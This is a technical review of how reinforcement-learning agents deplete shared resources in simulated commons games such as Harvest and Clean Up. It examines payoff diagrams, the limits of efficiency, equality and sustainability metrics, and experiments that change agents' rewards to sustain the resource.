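The payoff diagram for independent learners had two equilibria. In one, two agents cooperated and two defected. In the other, all four cooperated and the total return was the highest possible. Agents stuck in the first equilibrium have a coordination problem, since none would gain by changing policy alone. The diagrams for six of the seven algorithms met the researchers' conditions for a social dilemma. The exception was NeurComm, whose agents learn to send messages to one another and had no incentive to defect.

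Every test used the same valves, water and rewards, so the differences came from the policies. Whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore depend on which policies the agents can choose from.

Pretorius and colleagues merged fear and greed into one condition because they thought the names were too human for an engineered system. That condition can identify a dilemma but no longer distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

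### A signal that leaves the payoffs unchanged

Another way to look for a coordination problem is to help agents coordinate without changing their rewards. Danassis, Erden and Faltings did this in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), using a simulated fishery with up to 64 independent PPO agents. Each agent saw only its own previous effort and reward, not the fish stock or the other agents. In one of the two conditions compared, all the agents also saw the same number, which cycled through a fixed sequence like the days of the week. The number did not directly affect the fish or anyone's catch.

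The researchers varied how scarce the fish were and counted a fishery as sustained if it lasted for all 500 steps of an episode. With the signal, fisheries were sustained across a range of conditions that was 46% wider on average, with increases from 17% to 300% depending on the group. With 32 or 64 agents, the fishery survived under scarcity only with the signal. Total earnings rose by 258% on average, though some of the largest gains are probably that large because the agents earned so little without the signal.

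The agents used the signal to take turns. In one run with four agents, two fished on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. In a group that sustained its fishery without the signal, under the same conditions, all four agents fished at every step, at about 40% of full effort. In a run with two agents and three numbers, each agent fished on one number and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover. Cycles of 16 to 48 numbers all helped groups of 32 agents, so the cycle length didn't have to match the number of agents.

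In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such a signal would be useless to self-interested agents, because taking more earns one extra unit whatever number appears. The improvement therefore suggests that the fishery isn't simply a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that part of the difficulty is coordination. The pattern looks more like Chicken than a stag hunt, because the agents had to settle who would fish and who would rest.

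The experiment doesn't show that the agents' interests no longer conflicted, because Danassis and colleagues did not report whether an agent could have earned more by also fishing on its rest days. The signal may instead have made learning easier by making the other agents more predictable. It also didn't help with every algorithm. Agents trained with DDPG, another method for learning continuous actions, never sustained the fishery, with or without the signal.

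The stopping rule also weakens the claim of lasting sustainability. Training could end once the fishery had lasted at least 95% of the maximum length in 200 consecutive episodes and total earnings had levelled off. The researchers then filled in the remaining episodes with the average of the last 200. But agents could still learn to overfish after 200 good episodes. In the 2017 orchard, apples were plentiful for about 900 episodes before the collapse. The rule applied both with and without the signal, so it doesn't explain the difference in results.

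### Two policies in place of all possible ones

A Schelling diagram reduces a wide range of behaviour to two fixed policies, cooperation and defection. An equilibrium in the diagram is only an equilibrium for agents choosing between those two, and an agent might do better with a third. For example, it might hold back until a rival approaches the patch and then eat quickly, or spare apples only where it can guard them. A policy that punishes defectors could also make defection the worse choice, even where the diagram shows that defection always earns more reward.

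The policies also stop learning before the test begins, so the diagram shows what an agent would gain by switching policies, but not whether trial and error would lead it to switch or how the others would later adapt. Willis and colleagues took each kind of policy from a single training run, so averaging over their 225 episodes reduces the effect of chance in individual episodes but doesn't account for differences between training runs.

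A stronger test of mutual restraint would be to fix the policies of six restrained agents in the orchard and train a seventh on its own reward alone. If the seventh learned to deplete the patches and earned more than the others had when all seven were restrained, mutual restraint would not be an equilibrium. If it repeatedly learned restraint from different starting policies, that would be much stronger evidence of a coordination problem than a comparison of two fixed policies.

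## What an individual return records and what it leaves out

In the 2017 result, the agents' catches in the depleted phase fell to less than half their starting level, so "depletion despite high individual returns" is wrong as a description of how many apples they caught. The phrase can still be true if "high" refers to the harvest rate early in an episode, the discounted return, one particular agent's return, or a comparison with something worse.

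### When depletion and high returns go together

Agents that deplete an orchard earn quickly at first. In one group studied by Mohamed and colleagues, seven PPO agents learned only from their own rewards. If they harvested at a steady rate until the apples ran out, they took about 2.3 apples per step until around step 92. The most productive group in the same study, whose rewards also depended on one another's harvests, had a total return of 744 and ate the average apple at step 349. Assuming a steady rate again, it took about 1.1 apples per step for some 700 steps. A ranking based on only the first 90 steps would therefore have put the depleting group first.

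A single agent can also do well while the group does badly. In the 2017 experiment, the lone tagger earned more than the eleven agents that depleted the rest of the map. Mohamed and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which each agent's reward included the average outcome of the others. The group's total return was 657, of which one agent earned about 560 and the poorest less than 1. On average, apples were gone by step 195, so the orchard was probably bare for much of the episode. Judged only by its training curve, the leading agent would still have looked very successful.

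"High" may also mean only that an agent earns more by depleting the resource than it would by being the only one to hold back. The payoff diagrams of Willis and colleagues and of SocialJax support this, since an agent surrounded by defectors earned more by defecting too. But depletion is then only the better of two bad choices, and an agent can still earn more by taking the last apple when every agent's return is close to zero.

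### A discounting example

A hypothetical example illustrates the discounted return. One agent eats ten apples in the first ten steps and then finds nothing. Another eats one apple every ten steps for 1,000 steps, starting immediately.

| Harvest | Total | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Discounted, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten apples in the first ten steps | 10 | 6.51 | 9.56 | 9.96 |
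| One apple every ten steps | 100 | 1.54 | 10.46 | 63.5 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the value used in 2017, the restrained agent's discounted return is only about 9% higher than the other agent's, although it catches ten times as much. This assumes that the restrained agent eats its first apple immediately. If it starts nine steps later, its return drops to 9.55, which is lower than the other agent's.

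These values apply only at the start of the episode. By step 10, the fast agent has nothing left to collect, so its discounted return from then on is zero, while the restrained agent's is still about 10.5. Agents train on every part of an episode, so they can learn that a bare orchard is worthless. But the barren steps are discounted so heavily at the start, when the agents are stripping the orchard, that the loss hardly affects their choice.

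Perolat and colleagues write that agents in the original experiment can become more competent without improving their expected discounted returns, but their group curves show efficiency, which weights every step equally. Suppose a group's harvest halves because the agents collect apples at the old rate for 500 steps and then run out. Their discounted return at the start of the episode falls by less than 1%. If they collect the same smaller harvest mostly in the first 100 steps, their discounted return rises. The return that the agents were learning to maximise may therefore have held steady or increased while their harvest halved.

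### What the reward omits

An agent's return does not include the apples that the others lose because of its harvest. A plus-shaped patch with three apples on it supplies about one new apple every ten steps as long as the agents leave those three. An agent that strips the patch halfway through a 1,000-step episode gains three apples and prevents about 50 later ones. If twelve agents would have shared those 50 equally, the agent loses about four and the others together lose about 46. Its return includes only its own loss of four, which a discount factor of 0.99 reduces to about 0.8 of an apple at the time it strips the patch. The learning objective therefore favours stripping the patch, although the agent would have finished with slightly more apples if everyone had left those three.

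The return also leaves out the state of the stock. An apple is worth 1 whether it comes from a full patch or is the last one on the map. The agent can see nearby apples, so its policy can respond to a thinning patch, but its reward does not fall until there are fewer apples to pick. For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues added a separate measure to every environment because the return alone could not capture how agents behaved. In the harvest games, this measure is the number of apples left on the map.

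An individual return also doesn't show how reward is distributed between agents, and neither does the sum of all returns. Wei and colleagues warn that a single number can hide high inequality. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, one of the most productive groups trained by Mohamed and colleagues collected 1,530 apples per episode, but two of its five agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest agent earned nothing.

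An agent also never learns what restraint would earn if everyone held back, which is the case that matters most. If it spares an apple and a neighbour eats the apple, it correctly learns that restraint earned nothing among greedy neighbours. To find out what shared restraint earns, the agents would have to try it together. At the final exploration rate in the 2017 experiments, each agent took one action in ten at random, so all twelve would act randomly in the same step about once in a trillion steps, and one step of random actions would not amount to restraint.

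Language models can reach the same conclusion in words. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models play a harvest game five times on the same map while keeping notes. When the most successful model played, all the agents were copies of it. From the third game on, almost all of them wrote that holding back was not worthwhile because the others stripped the patches anyway.

Finally, a falling return doesn't show whether the agent or its neighbours have changed, yet the learning rule treats any fall as evidence about the agent's own actions. A high return can mislead in the same way. In the cleaning game of *OpenSocialJax*, some agents decided after a successful trial to harvest and leave the cleaning to others. Guo and colleagues suggest that these agents credited their apples mainly to their own harvesting because they saw only their own rewards. Four of the eight models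 cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result.

### A defect of the signal or of the measurement

Perolat and colleagues call a single agent's return a "poor indicator" of the group's behaviour. A researcher can fix this measurement problem by measuring more, but that doesn't change the agents' behaviour, because they still learn only from their own rewards. The four group metrics used in 2017 made the collapse easier to interpret but no less likely. Conversely, a new reward can change the agents' behaviour while the researcher still tracks a number that obscures the result.

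Researchers can find some of the information an individual return leaves out by looking at all the agents' returns, but some of it requires a separate experiment.

| Missing from one agent's return | Visible in all the agents' returns? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the others | Only in part | The others' returns with and without that agent's harvest |
| State of the stock | No | A count of the apples at each step |
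| Distribution between agents | Yes | A comparison of the returns |
| Result of refraining | No | A run in which the agent, or the whole group, refrains |
| Whose behaviour changed the return | No | A test of the same agent among different neighbours |

Caftory and colleagues ranked whole episodes by a group metric and trained the agents on a reward that a neural network had learned from those rankings. When the metric was efficiency, the group escaped the collapse, but equality steadily declined under one of their two methods. Efficiency doesn't depend on who gets the apples, so a reward derived from it gave the agents no reason to share them. They also point out that one score for a whole episode makes it hard to credit short or rare actions that have large effects on the group. Eating the last apple in a patch is one such action.

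### Where the group metrics mislead

Four invented groups show how much a single group metric can miss. Each has four agents and plays for 1,000 steps.

| Harvest | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 apples each, spread over the episode | 0.20 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 50 apples each, all in the first 100 steps | 0.20 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 170 apples for one agent and 10 for each of the others, spread over the episode | 0.20 | 0.40 | 500 |
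| 5 apples each, spread over the episode | 0.02 | 1.00 | 500 |

Efficiency is the same for the steady group, the group that strips its orchard, and the group in which one agent takes nearly everything. Equality and sustainability distinguish the three groups, but both are as high for the group whose agents collect five apples each as for the one whose agents collect 50 each.

Equality is high whenever all the agents are equally badly off. *The Big Tradeoff averted (2025)* describes the outcome of self-interested play in its resource game as equality in the destruction of the resource. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to control ten agents in a version of Clean Up that deducts points from agents for cleaning. In one run, all the agents cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00, the maximum, while the group lost 2.87 points per step.

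The equality metric also gives odd values in extreme cases. If four agents find only two apples, equality can't be higher than 0.5, however fairly they behave. If fines or costs make some returns negative, equality can fall below zero, and in one set of Gallego's runs it averaged −0.59. Papers also scale the metric differently. When one of two agents takes everything, the 2017 formula gives 0.5, while the version used by Wei and colleagues gives 0.

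Equal returns may also be the wrong standard when agents differ in what they can do or what they value, a case that *Fairness over Equality* notes researchers rarely consider. Mohamed and colleagues tried a version of Clean Up in which two of the five agents got a reward of 2 for each apple and the rest got 1. All five ate about the same number of apples, but those two ended up with roughly twice the return, which the equality metric would have recorded as inequality.

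Sustainability depends only on when agents eat, so steadily eating a few apples from one surviving patch scores as well as steadily harvesting a full orchard. The metric also averages each agent's eating times before averaging across the group, so a single late apple can count as much as another agent's entire harvest. Suppose eleven agents strip the map, eating their apples at step 50 on average, and the twelfth finds one leftover apple at step 950. Sustainability is 50 for the eleven alone and 125 for the whole group. The formula is undefined for an agent that eats nothing.

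A later average harvest doesn't guarantee a better outcome either. Mohamed and colleagues trained one group of agents with a penalty for earning more or less than the others. These agents ate apples at step 88 on average, almost twice as late as agents with ordinary rewards, but their total return averaged −1,935 because they fined one another with the beam.

The peace metric counts only tagging, although *Fairness over Equality* interprets it as the degree to which agents defect. The 2017 agents depleted their orchard while they were rarely tagging one another, and the stock later recovered as peace declined.

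Counting the apples left on the map measures the stock more directly, but the count also stays high if nobody harvests. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their results illustrate it. On the open map, agents with a common reward left about 24 apples and had a total return of 420. Agents using another method at its most altruistic setting left about 38 but earned only 255. The researchers explain that altruistic agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them. By this count alone, the altruistic agents did better, even though many of the apples they left benefited nobody.

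### Newer measures

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues record the step at which agents eat the last apple, after which nothing can grow back. This shows clearly when the collapse happens, which an average harvest time does not. But an orchard with one apple left still counts as alive, and a group that never eats gets the best possible score. The measure also misses the loss of every patch but the last.

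Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, count how often agents eat the last apple and treat this as a sign of selfishness. In their larger test, with four agents and three apple trees, ordinary PPO agents ate the last apple in 25 of 50 episodes, while agents that acted at random did so in all 50. Random agents have no interests to pursue, so the count is evidence that a resource collapsed but not that greed caused the collapse.

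A group's total return can be high even when its poorest agent does badly. Gallego used an AI agent to improve the way language models write programs for Clean Up. With one of the models, programs selected for efficiency earned the group 3.20 points per step but left the poorest agent with a return of −211 for the episode. When the goal was to raise the poorest agent's return instead, that return reached 290, and the group still earned 3.16 points per step.

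Nash welfare combines the amount that a group earns with how evenly it is divided. For returns that are not negative, Mohamed and colleagues compute it as

Nash welfare = exp[ (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + Rᵢ) ] − 1

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the agents' returns, with 1 added to each return so that a single zero doesn't make the product zero. If four agents each earn 50, Nash welfare is 50. If one earns 170 and the other three earn 10 each, the total is the same but Nash welfare is about 21. The researchers average each agent's return over many episodes before applying the formula, so agents that take turns at a job that lowers their own return don't appear unequal just because only one of them does it in each episode.

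However, neither the poorest agent's return nor Nash welfare reflects the timing of a group's harvest. In the invented example, both would be 50 for the steady group and for the group that strips its orchard in 100 steps. The Commons Harvest results show that this omission matters in practice.

| What the agents' reward includes | Total return | Poorest agent's return | Nash welfare | Average step at which apples are eaten |
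|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own harvest | 211 | 27.9 | 30.1 | 46 |
| Own harvest, rescaled | 302 | 31.2 | 42.0 | 108 |
| Own harvest plus the others' average outcome | 657 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 195 |
| Own harvest plus a weighted mix of own and others' outcomes | 744 | 3.2 | 26.5 | 349 |

The agents that learned only from their own harvest emptied the orchard almost immediately, but they did better than the two groups that ate their apples latest, measured either by the group's poorest member or by Nash welfare. The agents that scored best on both measures had a reward that contained no information about the others. Mohamed and colleagues therefore do not treat high Nash welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation.

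Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues combine four indicators into one resilience score: each agent's consumption, the apples available, the inequality of consumption, and a hunger index based on how long agents wait between apples. They disturb the game, for example by suddenly removing apples, and compare the group's results with those from an undisturbed run. The score is the harmonic mean of the results for each indicator, so one bad result lowers it sharply. Three indicators at 1 and one at 0.25 give 0.57, while an ordinary average would give 0.81.

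Even so, several of the rewards the researchers tested produced high resilience scores by making agents so cautious that they harvested little. This is probably because the score compares a group's performance under disturbance with its own undisturbed performance, so a group that harvests little in either condition can still score well. The researchers therefore chose their final reward based on resilience, total reward, how often agents ate the last apple, and how much the results varied between episodes.

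## Experiments that change the reward

If agents deplete a shared resource because their rewards leave something out, adding the missing part should prevent the depletion. Researchers have tried giving agents a share of one another's harvest, a penalty for earning more or less than their neighbours, a reward learned from the results of whole episodes, and a reward for a good reputation.

A change can prevent depletion without supplying what the individual reward left out, so how it prevents depletion matters as much as whether it does. In the 2017 game, the beam preserved the apples without adding anything to the agents' rewards, because it removed harvesters from the orchard. A new reward can also preserve apples indirectly, for example by making agents idle or setting them against one another.

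### Giving agents a share of the others' losses

The most direct test adds the losses that an agent's harvest causes to others. In a reward exchange, each agent keeps a fixed share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If there are n agents and agent i's own return is Rᵢ, the agent learns from

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + [(1 − s) / (n − 1)] Σⱼ Rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other agents. At s = 1 this is the individual reward. At s = 1/n every agent's harvest counts equally, so all the agents receive the same signal, a common reward.

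Suppose seven agents share an orchard, and taking a certain apple now would leave each of them with half an apple less later. With individual rewards, the nearest agent gains 1 and loses 0.5, so it takes the apple, although the group loses 3.5 apples to gain one. With s = 0.4, the agent keeps only 0.4 of its net gain of 0.5, which is 0.2. It also receives a tenth of each other agent's reward, so their six losses of half an apple reduce its reward by 0.3. Taking the apple would now give it a total of −0.1, so it does better to leave the apple.

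More generally, if the group loses L later apples when an agent takes one now, and the loss is spread evenly among all n agents, taking the apple increases the agent's total reward only when L is less than ns. For seven agents, that limit is 7 apples with individual rewards, 2.8 at s = 0.4, and 1 with a common reward. The calculation leaves out discounting and the chance that another agent would take the apple anyway.

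Willis and colleagues tested reward exchange on groups of seven agents that had already learned to strip the orchard. They lowered s in steps and trained the agents for 9,000 episodes at each value.

| Share kept, s | Average total return | Standard deviation across five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

At 0.46 and 0.33, the totals varied so much between seeds that some groups had probably recovered while others had not. At 0.29, all five groups had recovered. The self-interest level of a game is the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while the group still learns to cooperate. The researchers estimated it as the largest share at which the total return was not statistically worse than the best they had measured, which was at least 0.29 but below 0.33. At 0.29, an agent gets about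 40% as much reward from an apple a neighbour eats as from one it eats itself.

The groups with a lower s had also trained for longer, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Results from agents that went straight from training alone into the seven-agent game make this less likely. These agents failed to cooperate with individual rewards, but learned to cooperate at the self-interest level or with a common reward. Agents with s slightly above that level also learned to cooperate, though more slowly. Agents may therefore need to share less to avoid depletion than to escape it once they have learned to be greedy.

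These results strongly support the externality argument, because only the reward changed while the map, the regrowth rule and the algorithm stayed the same. But the recovery was incomplete, since even the best groups collected less than a single trained agent had alone on the same map. With a common reward, all seven agents would have received more reward if one had harvested as it had learned to do alone while the other six waited in an empty corner and received their shares. The agents' interests did not conflict with that arrangement, so Willis and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating independent learners.

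### Walls and common rewards

How much agents need to share also depends on the map. For SocialJax, Guo and colleagues trained seven agents at five levels of exchange, expressing each level as the value of a neighbour's apple relative to an agent's own. The table adds the corresponding share s.

| Worth of a neighbour's apple | Share kept, s | Open map | Closed map | Partnership map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
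| 0 (individual reward) | 1 | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (common reward) | 0.14 | 420 | 338 | 342 |

The lowest level of exchange hardly changed the return on the open map, but it more than doubled the return on the closed map, where each room has a single entrance. Guo and colleagues explain that restraint is harder when nothing divides the space. With walls, fewer agents share the loss from a greedy harvest, so each bears more of it. If three agents work in a room and a neighbour's apple is worth 0.25, an agent gains by taking an apple only if the three together lose fewer than 2 later apples as a result. On the open map, where all seven share the loss, the limit is 2.8. A room also protects its apples from a greedy agent that is busy elsewhere.

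The researchers consider a level of exchange sufficient if it achieves at least 95% of the best return. The two maps with rooms meet this criterion at 0.75, while the open map needs a common reward. The difference is small, however, because 393 is 94% of 420. The jump from 70 to 283 on the open map is more informative. It falls between shares of 0.40 and 0.25, a range that includes the self-interest level that Willis and colleagues found with different code and a different training procedure.

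A common reward removes the conflict of interest, but an agent can learn very little from it about its own actions. If seven agents harvest equally well and their luck varies independently, each accounts for only a seventh of the variation in the group's harvest. An agent may receive a high reward after a foolish move because two others happened to find a full patch. This is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier action, and whose, led to a reward. An agent that stands still also receives as much as one that works, so it may never learn to do anything useful. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. According to Hughes and colleagues, misleading group rewards become a bigger problem as the number of agents grows.

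In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, a common reward worked less well than a partly shared one. Guo and colleagues measured a return of 0 with individual rewards, 1,780 when a neighbour's apple was worth half as much as an agent's own, and 970 with a common reward. In the orchard, returns kept rising as agents shared more of the reward, up to a fully common reward. Idleness does less harm there than in Clean Up, because apples grow without anyone's help and an idle agent doesn't pick them.

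A common reward doesn't always prevent depletion. When Wei and colleagues gave it to two A2C agents in Harvest, the total return rose and then fell, as it did with individual rewards, and hardly any apples were left by the end of an episode. The pair collected 0.58 apples per step, compared with 0.49 for a pair with individual rewards. The comparison used a single seed, but it shows that agents with identical interests can still fail to learn restraint.

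### More for others, or equal shares?

Reward exchange makes an agent's reward depend on how much its neighbours harvest. Agents may instead need a reason to keep their returns equal. Two sets of experiments separate these ideas, and in both, fairness alone had little effect.

The first uses social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how a person weighs their own outcome against other people's. Guo and colleagues express it as an angle. If an agent's reward is rᵢ and the average reward of the others is r̄, the current angle is arctan(r̄ / rᵢ). Each agent has a target angle and pays a penalty for missing it:

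Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − current angle|

where w sets the strength of the penalty. A target of 0° favours outcomes in which only the agent itself earns anything, 45° favours equal rewards, and 90° favours outcomes in which only the others earn.

| Target angle | Return, open map | Return, closed map |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80 | 81 |
| 22.5° | 69 | 75 |
| 45° | 68 | 75 |
| 67.5° | 238 | 299 |
| 90° | 255 | 310 |

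A target of 45° did not prevent depletion. This makes sense because agents that strip an orchard together end up with similarly low rewards, so their angle is already close to 45° and their penalty is almost zero. At 67.5°, an agent avoids the penalty only if the others earn about 2.4 times as much as it does, which gives it a reason to leave apples for them. Seven agents can't all reach that target, but trying to reach it makes them limit their harvesting. The researchers tuned w at 90° and used the same value for the other angles, which may have put those angles at a disadvantage.

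Wei and colleagues combined concern for others with concern for equality in one formula. For two agents, it is

U = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R₁ is the agent's own discounted return and R₂ is the other's. A smaller α gives more weight to the other agent. At ρ = 1 only the weighted total matters, and lower values of ρ favour equal returns. In Harvest they used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.6. If both agents have a return of 10, U is 10. If the agent has 5 and its partner 15, U is about 11.6, and if these are reversed, U is about 7.5. With these settings an agent benefits more from its partner's success than from an equal split.

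The pair collected 0.72 apples per step, more than with any other reward tested, and kept harvesting at a steady rate until the end of the episode. The researchers then varied the two preferences separately. In groups of two, returns no longer fell late in training once α was low enough. In groups of five, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even an extreme value of −10 only reduced the problem. They conclude that fairness is less effective in this game because equality is so easy to achieve. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable, because the fairness test used larger groups, which are harder to keep from overharvesting.

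Both experiments suggest that the individual reward leaves out how much others can harvest, and that information about who has more is a poor substitute for it.

### A penalty that arrives in time

Even a sole user can overharvest if the loss comes too late to affect its learning. Hughes and colleagues tested whether a more immediate signal would help, using inequity aversion, a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain why people give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. With N agents, agent i receives

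Uᵢ = rᵢ − [αᵢ / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first penalty, weighted by αᵢ, applies when others have more than the agent, and the second, weighted by βᵢ, applies when the agent has more than the others. Because agents rarely eat at the same moment, the researchers replaced each reward in the two penalties with a running total in which older apples count for progressively less. Each agent could also see the running totals of all the others.

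They expected the two penalties to work in different ways. An agent that strips a patch soon gets ahead of its neighbours, so a penalty for being ahead applies long before the patch fails to regrow. A penalty for being behind affects the neighbours instead and gives them a reason to punish the greedy agent while it is still eating.

In Harvest, the penalty for being ahead helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it. The penalty for being behind helped much more, and a single agent with that penalty was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. That agent did this by using the beam, which in this version fines the target 50 points and the user 1.

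Such an agent learns to fire because firing can reduce its penalty. Suppose one neighbour's running total is 8 points higher than the agent's own, and the other three neighbours are level with the agent. With α = 5, the value that gave the strongest results, the penalty is 10 points per step. If the agent fires at the leader, it loses 1 point and falls 1 point behind each of the other three, but its penalty drops from 10 to 3.75.

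Hughes and colleagues attribute the weakness of the other penalty, the one for being ahead, to how quickly the arrangement of apples around an agent changes. Whether an agent is ahead depends on that exact arrangement, so the penalty is a noisy signal of whether its behaviour is sustainable. The penalty is also zero when all the agents deplete the orchard at the same rate.

The next experiment delayed the added signal to test whether timing mattered. In Harvest, effective policing emerged only if the penalty for being behind coincided with the overharvesting. In Clean Up, the useful signal was the penalty for being ahead, and delaying it removed the benefit. A delay barely changes the signal's content, so these results are good evidence that ordinary agents fail partly because consequences arrive late.

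The fines in Harvest gave greedy agents an immediate reason to stop, but the agents didn't learn to value future apples. Each successful shot took a total of 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples. The group ate far more apples than ordinary agents did but lost a large part of the gain to fines.

The benefit has also proved hard to reproduce. Mohamed and colleagues trained seven inequity-averse PPO agents that knew one another's rewards. The agents either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, with the disastrous returns already mentioned. Wei and colleagues trained a pair of inequity-averse agents that collected 0.43 apples per step, less than a pair with individual rewards. Whether the penalty leads to policing or to a harmful fight seems to depend on its weight, the size of the group and the learning algorithm.

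### A reward learned from group outcomes

In all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance what the agents should care about. Caftory and colleagues instead used the reward mentioned earlier, which a neural network learns from rankings of whole episodes, and told the network nothing about regrowth or lone apples. Training repeats four steps:

1. Five agents play an episode, and a program scores the whole episode with a group metric such as efficiency.
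2. The program compares stored episodes and records which one in each pair scored higher.
3. The network assigns a reward to every observation and action in the two episodes and adds them up. Training adjusts it so that the better episode gets the higher sum.
4. Each agent trains with PPO on the reward that the network predicts for its own observations and actions, in place of the reward for eating apples.

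The third step treats the difference between the two sums as a degree of confidence. If the sums for episodes x and y are Sₓ and Sᵧ, the predicted probability that x is better is

P(x better than y) = exp(Sₓ) / [exp(Sₓ) + exp(Sᵧ)]

If the network's rewards sum to 4 for episode x and 3 for episode y, the predicted probability that x is the better episode is 73%. If y was better, training lowers the rewards for what happened in x and raises those for what happened in y. Pairs with a larger difference in score have more weight in training. If the worse episodes often contain agents eating lone apples and the better ones don't, the network should gradually assign a lower reward to eating a lone apple.

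In the first of two variants, Joint-Episode, the network summed the rewards of all five agents before comparing episodes. In the second, Local-Trajectory, it compared individual agents, but each agent received its group's result, so an agent that had held back in a bad episode counted as a bad example.

Only the Joint-Episode network learned to predict a lower reward for eating an apple with no neighbours than for eating one with apples on all four sides. The Local-Trajectory network's predictions for the two cases did not differ significantly.

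Yet agents trained with either network escaped depletion, so the recovery can't have depended on recognising lone apples. Over five runs, neither variant was consistently better. The second network must have discouraged overharvesting in some other way, perhaps by changing how agents moved or how often they used the beam, but the researchers didn't identify how.

The experiment narrows down why PPO fails with the ordinary reward. PPO sustained the orchard when it had a different reward, so it could learn a sustainable policy. However, the network also trained on stored episodes, so its reward may have preserved information from before the collapse. Caftory and colleagues suspect that ordinary PPO loses this information.

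The choice of metric also matters. When the researchers scored episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality, the groups at first depleted the resource even more, but they eventually kept equality high without losing efficiency. All of these results relied on a program that scored episodes perfectly. Human judges would be less consistent, and the researchers tested only one game.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used a similar method but gave the learned reward more direct information about the stock. They let agents act at random for 500 episodes, ranked the episodes by the resilience score described earlier, and fitted a reward to the ranking. They tested the learned reward alone and combined with each agent's ordinary reward for eating. The most successful version combined the two rewards, and its learned part used six hand-picked quantities, including the number of apples left and the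 density of apples around each agent.

With two agents and one tree, the last apple disappeared in 13.2% of episodes. The larger test had four agents and three trees.

| Reward | Episodes in which the last apple was eaten | Average length of episode, out of 2,000 steps | Average apple consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 25 of 50 | 1,450 | 16.7 |
| Individual plus learned group reward | 6 of 50 | 1,923 | 22.9 |

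The agents ate more and the trees lasted longer, so the improvement didn't come from the agents being idle. But the handcrafted quantities already encoded much of the solution. Versions that used the raw game state did worse, probably because 500 episodes were too few to learn from.

### What agents can find out about one another

Most of these methods require agents, or the system that trains them, to have access to every agent's reward. Outside a simulation, agents with different owners may not have that access. Mohamed and colleagues therefore asked whether agents could estimate these rewards from what they observe.

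Each agent learned to predict its own reward from its own experience, for instance that stepping onto an apple is worth 1. It then applied the same prediction to its neighbours' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. In the version that worked best in Commons Harvest, these estimates changed how much credit each action received, but not the agent's reward. When an agent stripped a patch, its estimate of its neighbours' prospects fell and the action that had caused the damage lost credit, so the learning rule approximately accounted for the others' losses.

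Seven such agents collected about twice as many apples as ordinary PPO agents and, on average, ate them about four times as late in the episode. The control with rescaled rewards suggests that only part of this gain came from information about others. Agents that knew one another's true rewards collected even more apples, but one agent got nearly all of the extra. The method also assumes that every agent receives all the others' observations and actions during training, and in these experiments all the agents valued apples equally.

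Reputation requires less detailed information. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva trained ten DQN agents in a version of Harvest where agents can fire a beam that temporarily removes its target. Each agent rated the others it could see, according to fixed rules. It lowered its rating of an agent that ate one of the last two apples in view, and raised its rating of one that stood beside such an apple and left it uneaten. If no apples were in view, it lowered its rating of every agent nearby. Firing at an agent in good standing also harmed the shooter's reputation, but firing at one in bad standing did not.

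An agent's reputation was the recent average of all these opinions, a number between −1 and 1, and the agent received it as an extra reward at every step. This was a strong incentive, since a reputation of 0.5 gave an agent as much reward in two steps as eating an apple did.

With individual rewards alone, the average return reached about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50. When agents were also rewarded for reputation, it rose above 110. Wu and Silva also varied whether agents shared their opinions of others with no one, with neighbours, or with the whole group. Returns exceeded 110 in all three cases, so most of the gain came from rewarding reputation rather than from sharing opinions. Wider sharing made the harvest more sustainable and more consistent across the ten runs. Sharing with the whole group produced the highest return but the lowest equality, possibly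 because the whole group targeted agents with bad reputations.

The AI Safety Camp project had shown its agents a similar reputation score without making it part of their reward, and their behaviour barely changed. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that showing agents information is less effective than rewarding them for acting on it.

Reputation also worked partly because the rules already described good behaviour in this orchard. The experiment shows that agents can learn restraint when somebody rewards it, but not that they would invent such rules themselves. Wu and Silva assume that all agents report their opinions truthfully, although an agent might benefit from spreading false ones about its rivals.

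### Would self-interested owners agree?

A designer who controls all the agents can give them any reward. But if each agent has a different owner, each owner can choose what its agent learns from, and an owner who cares only about its own harvest has little reason to choose restraint. In the seven-agent payoff diagram discussed earlier, an agent always earned more with the greedy policy, no matter how many of the others were restrained. The owners would therefore still face the dilemma that the designed rewards removed for the agents.

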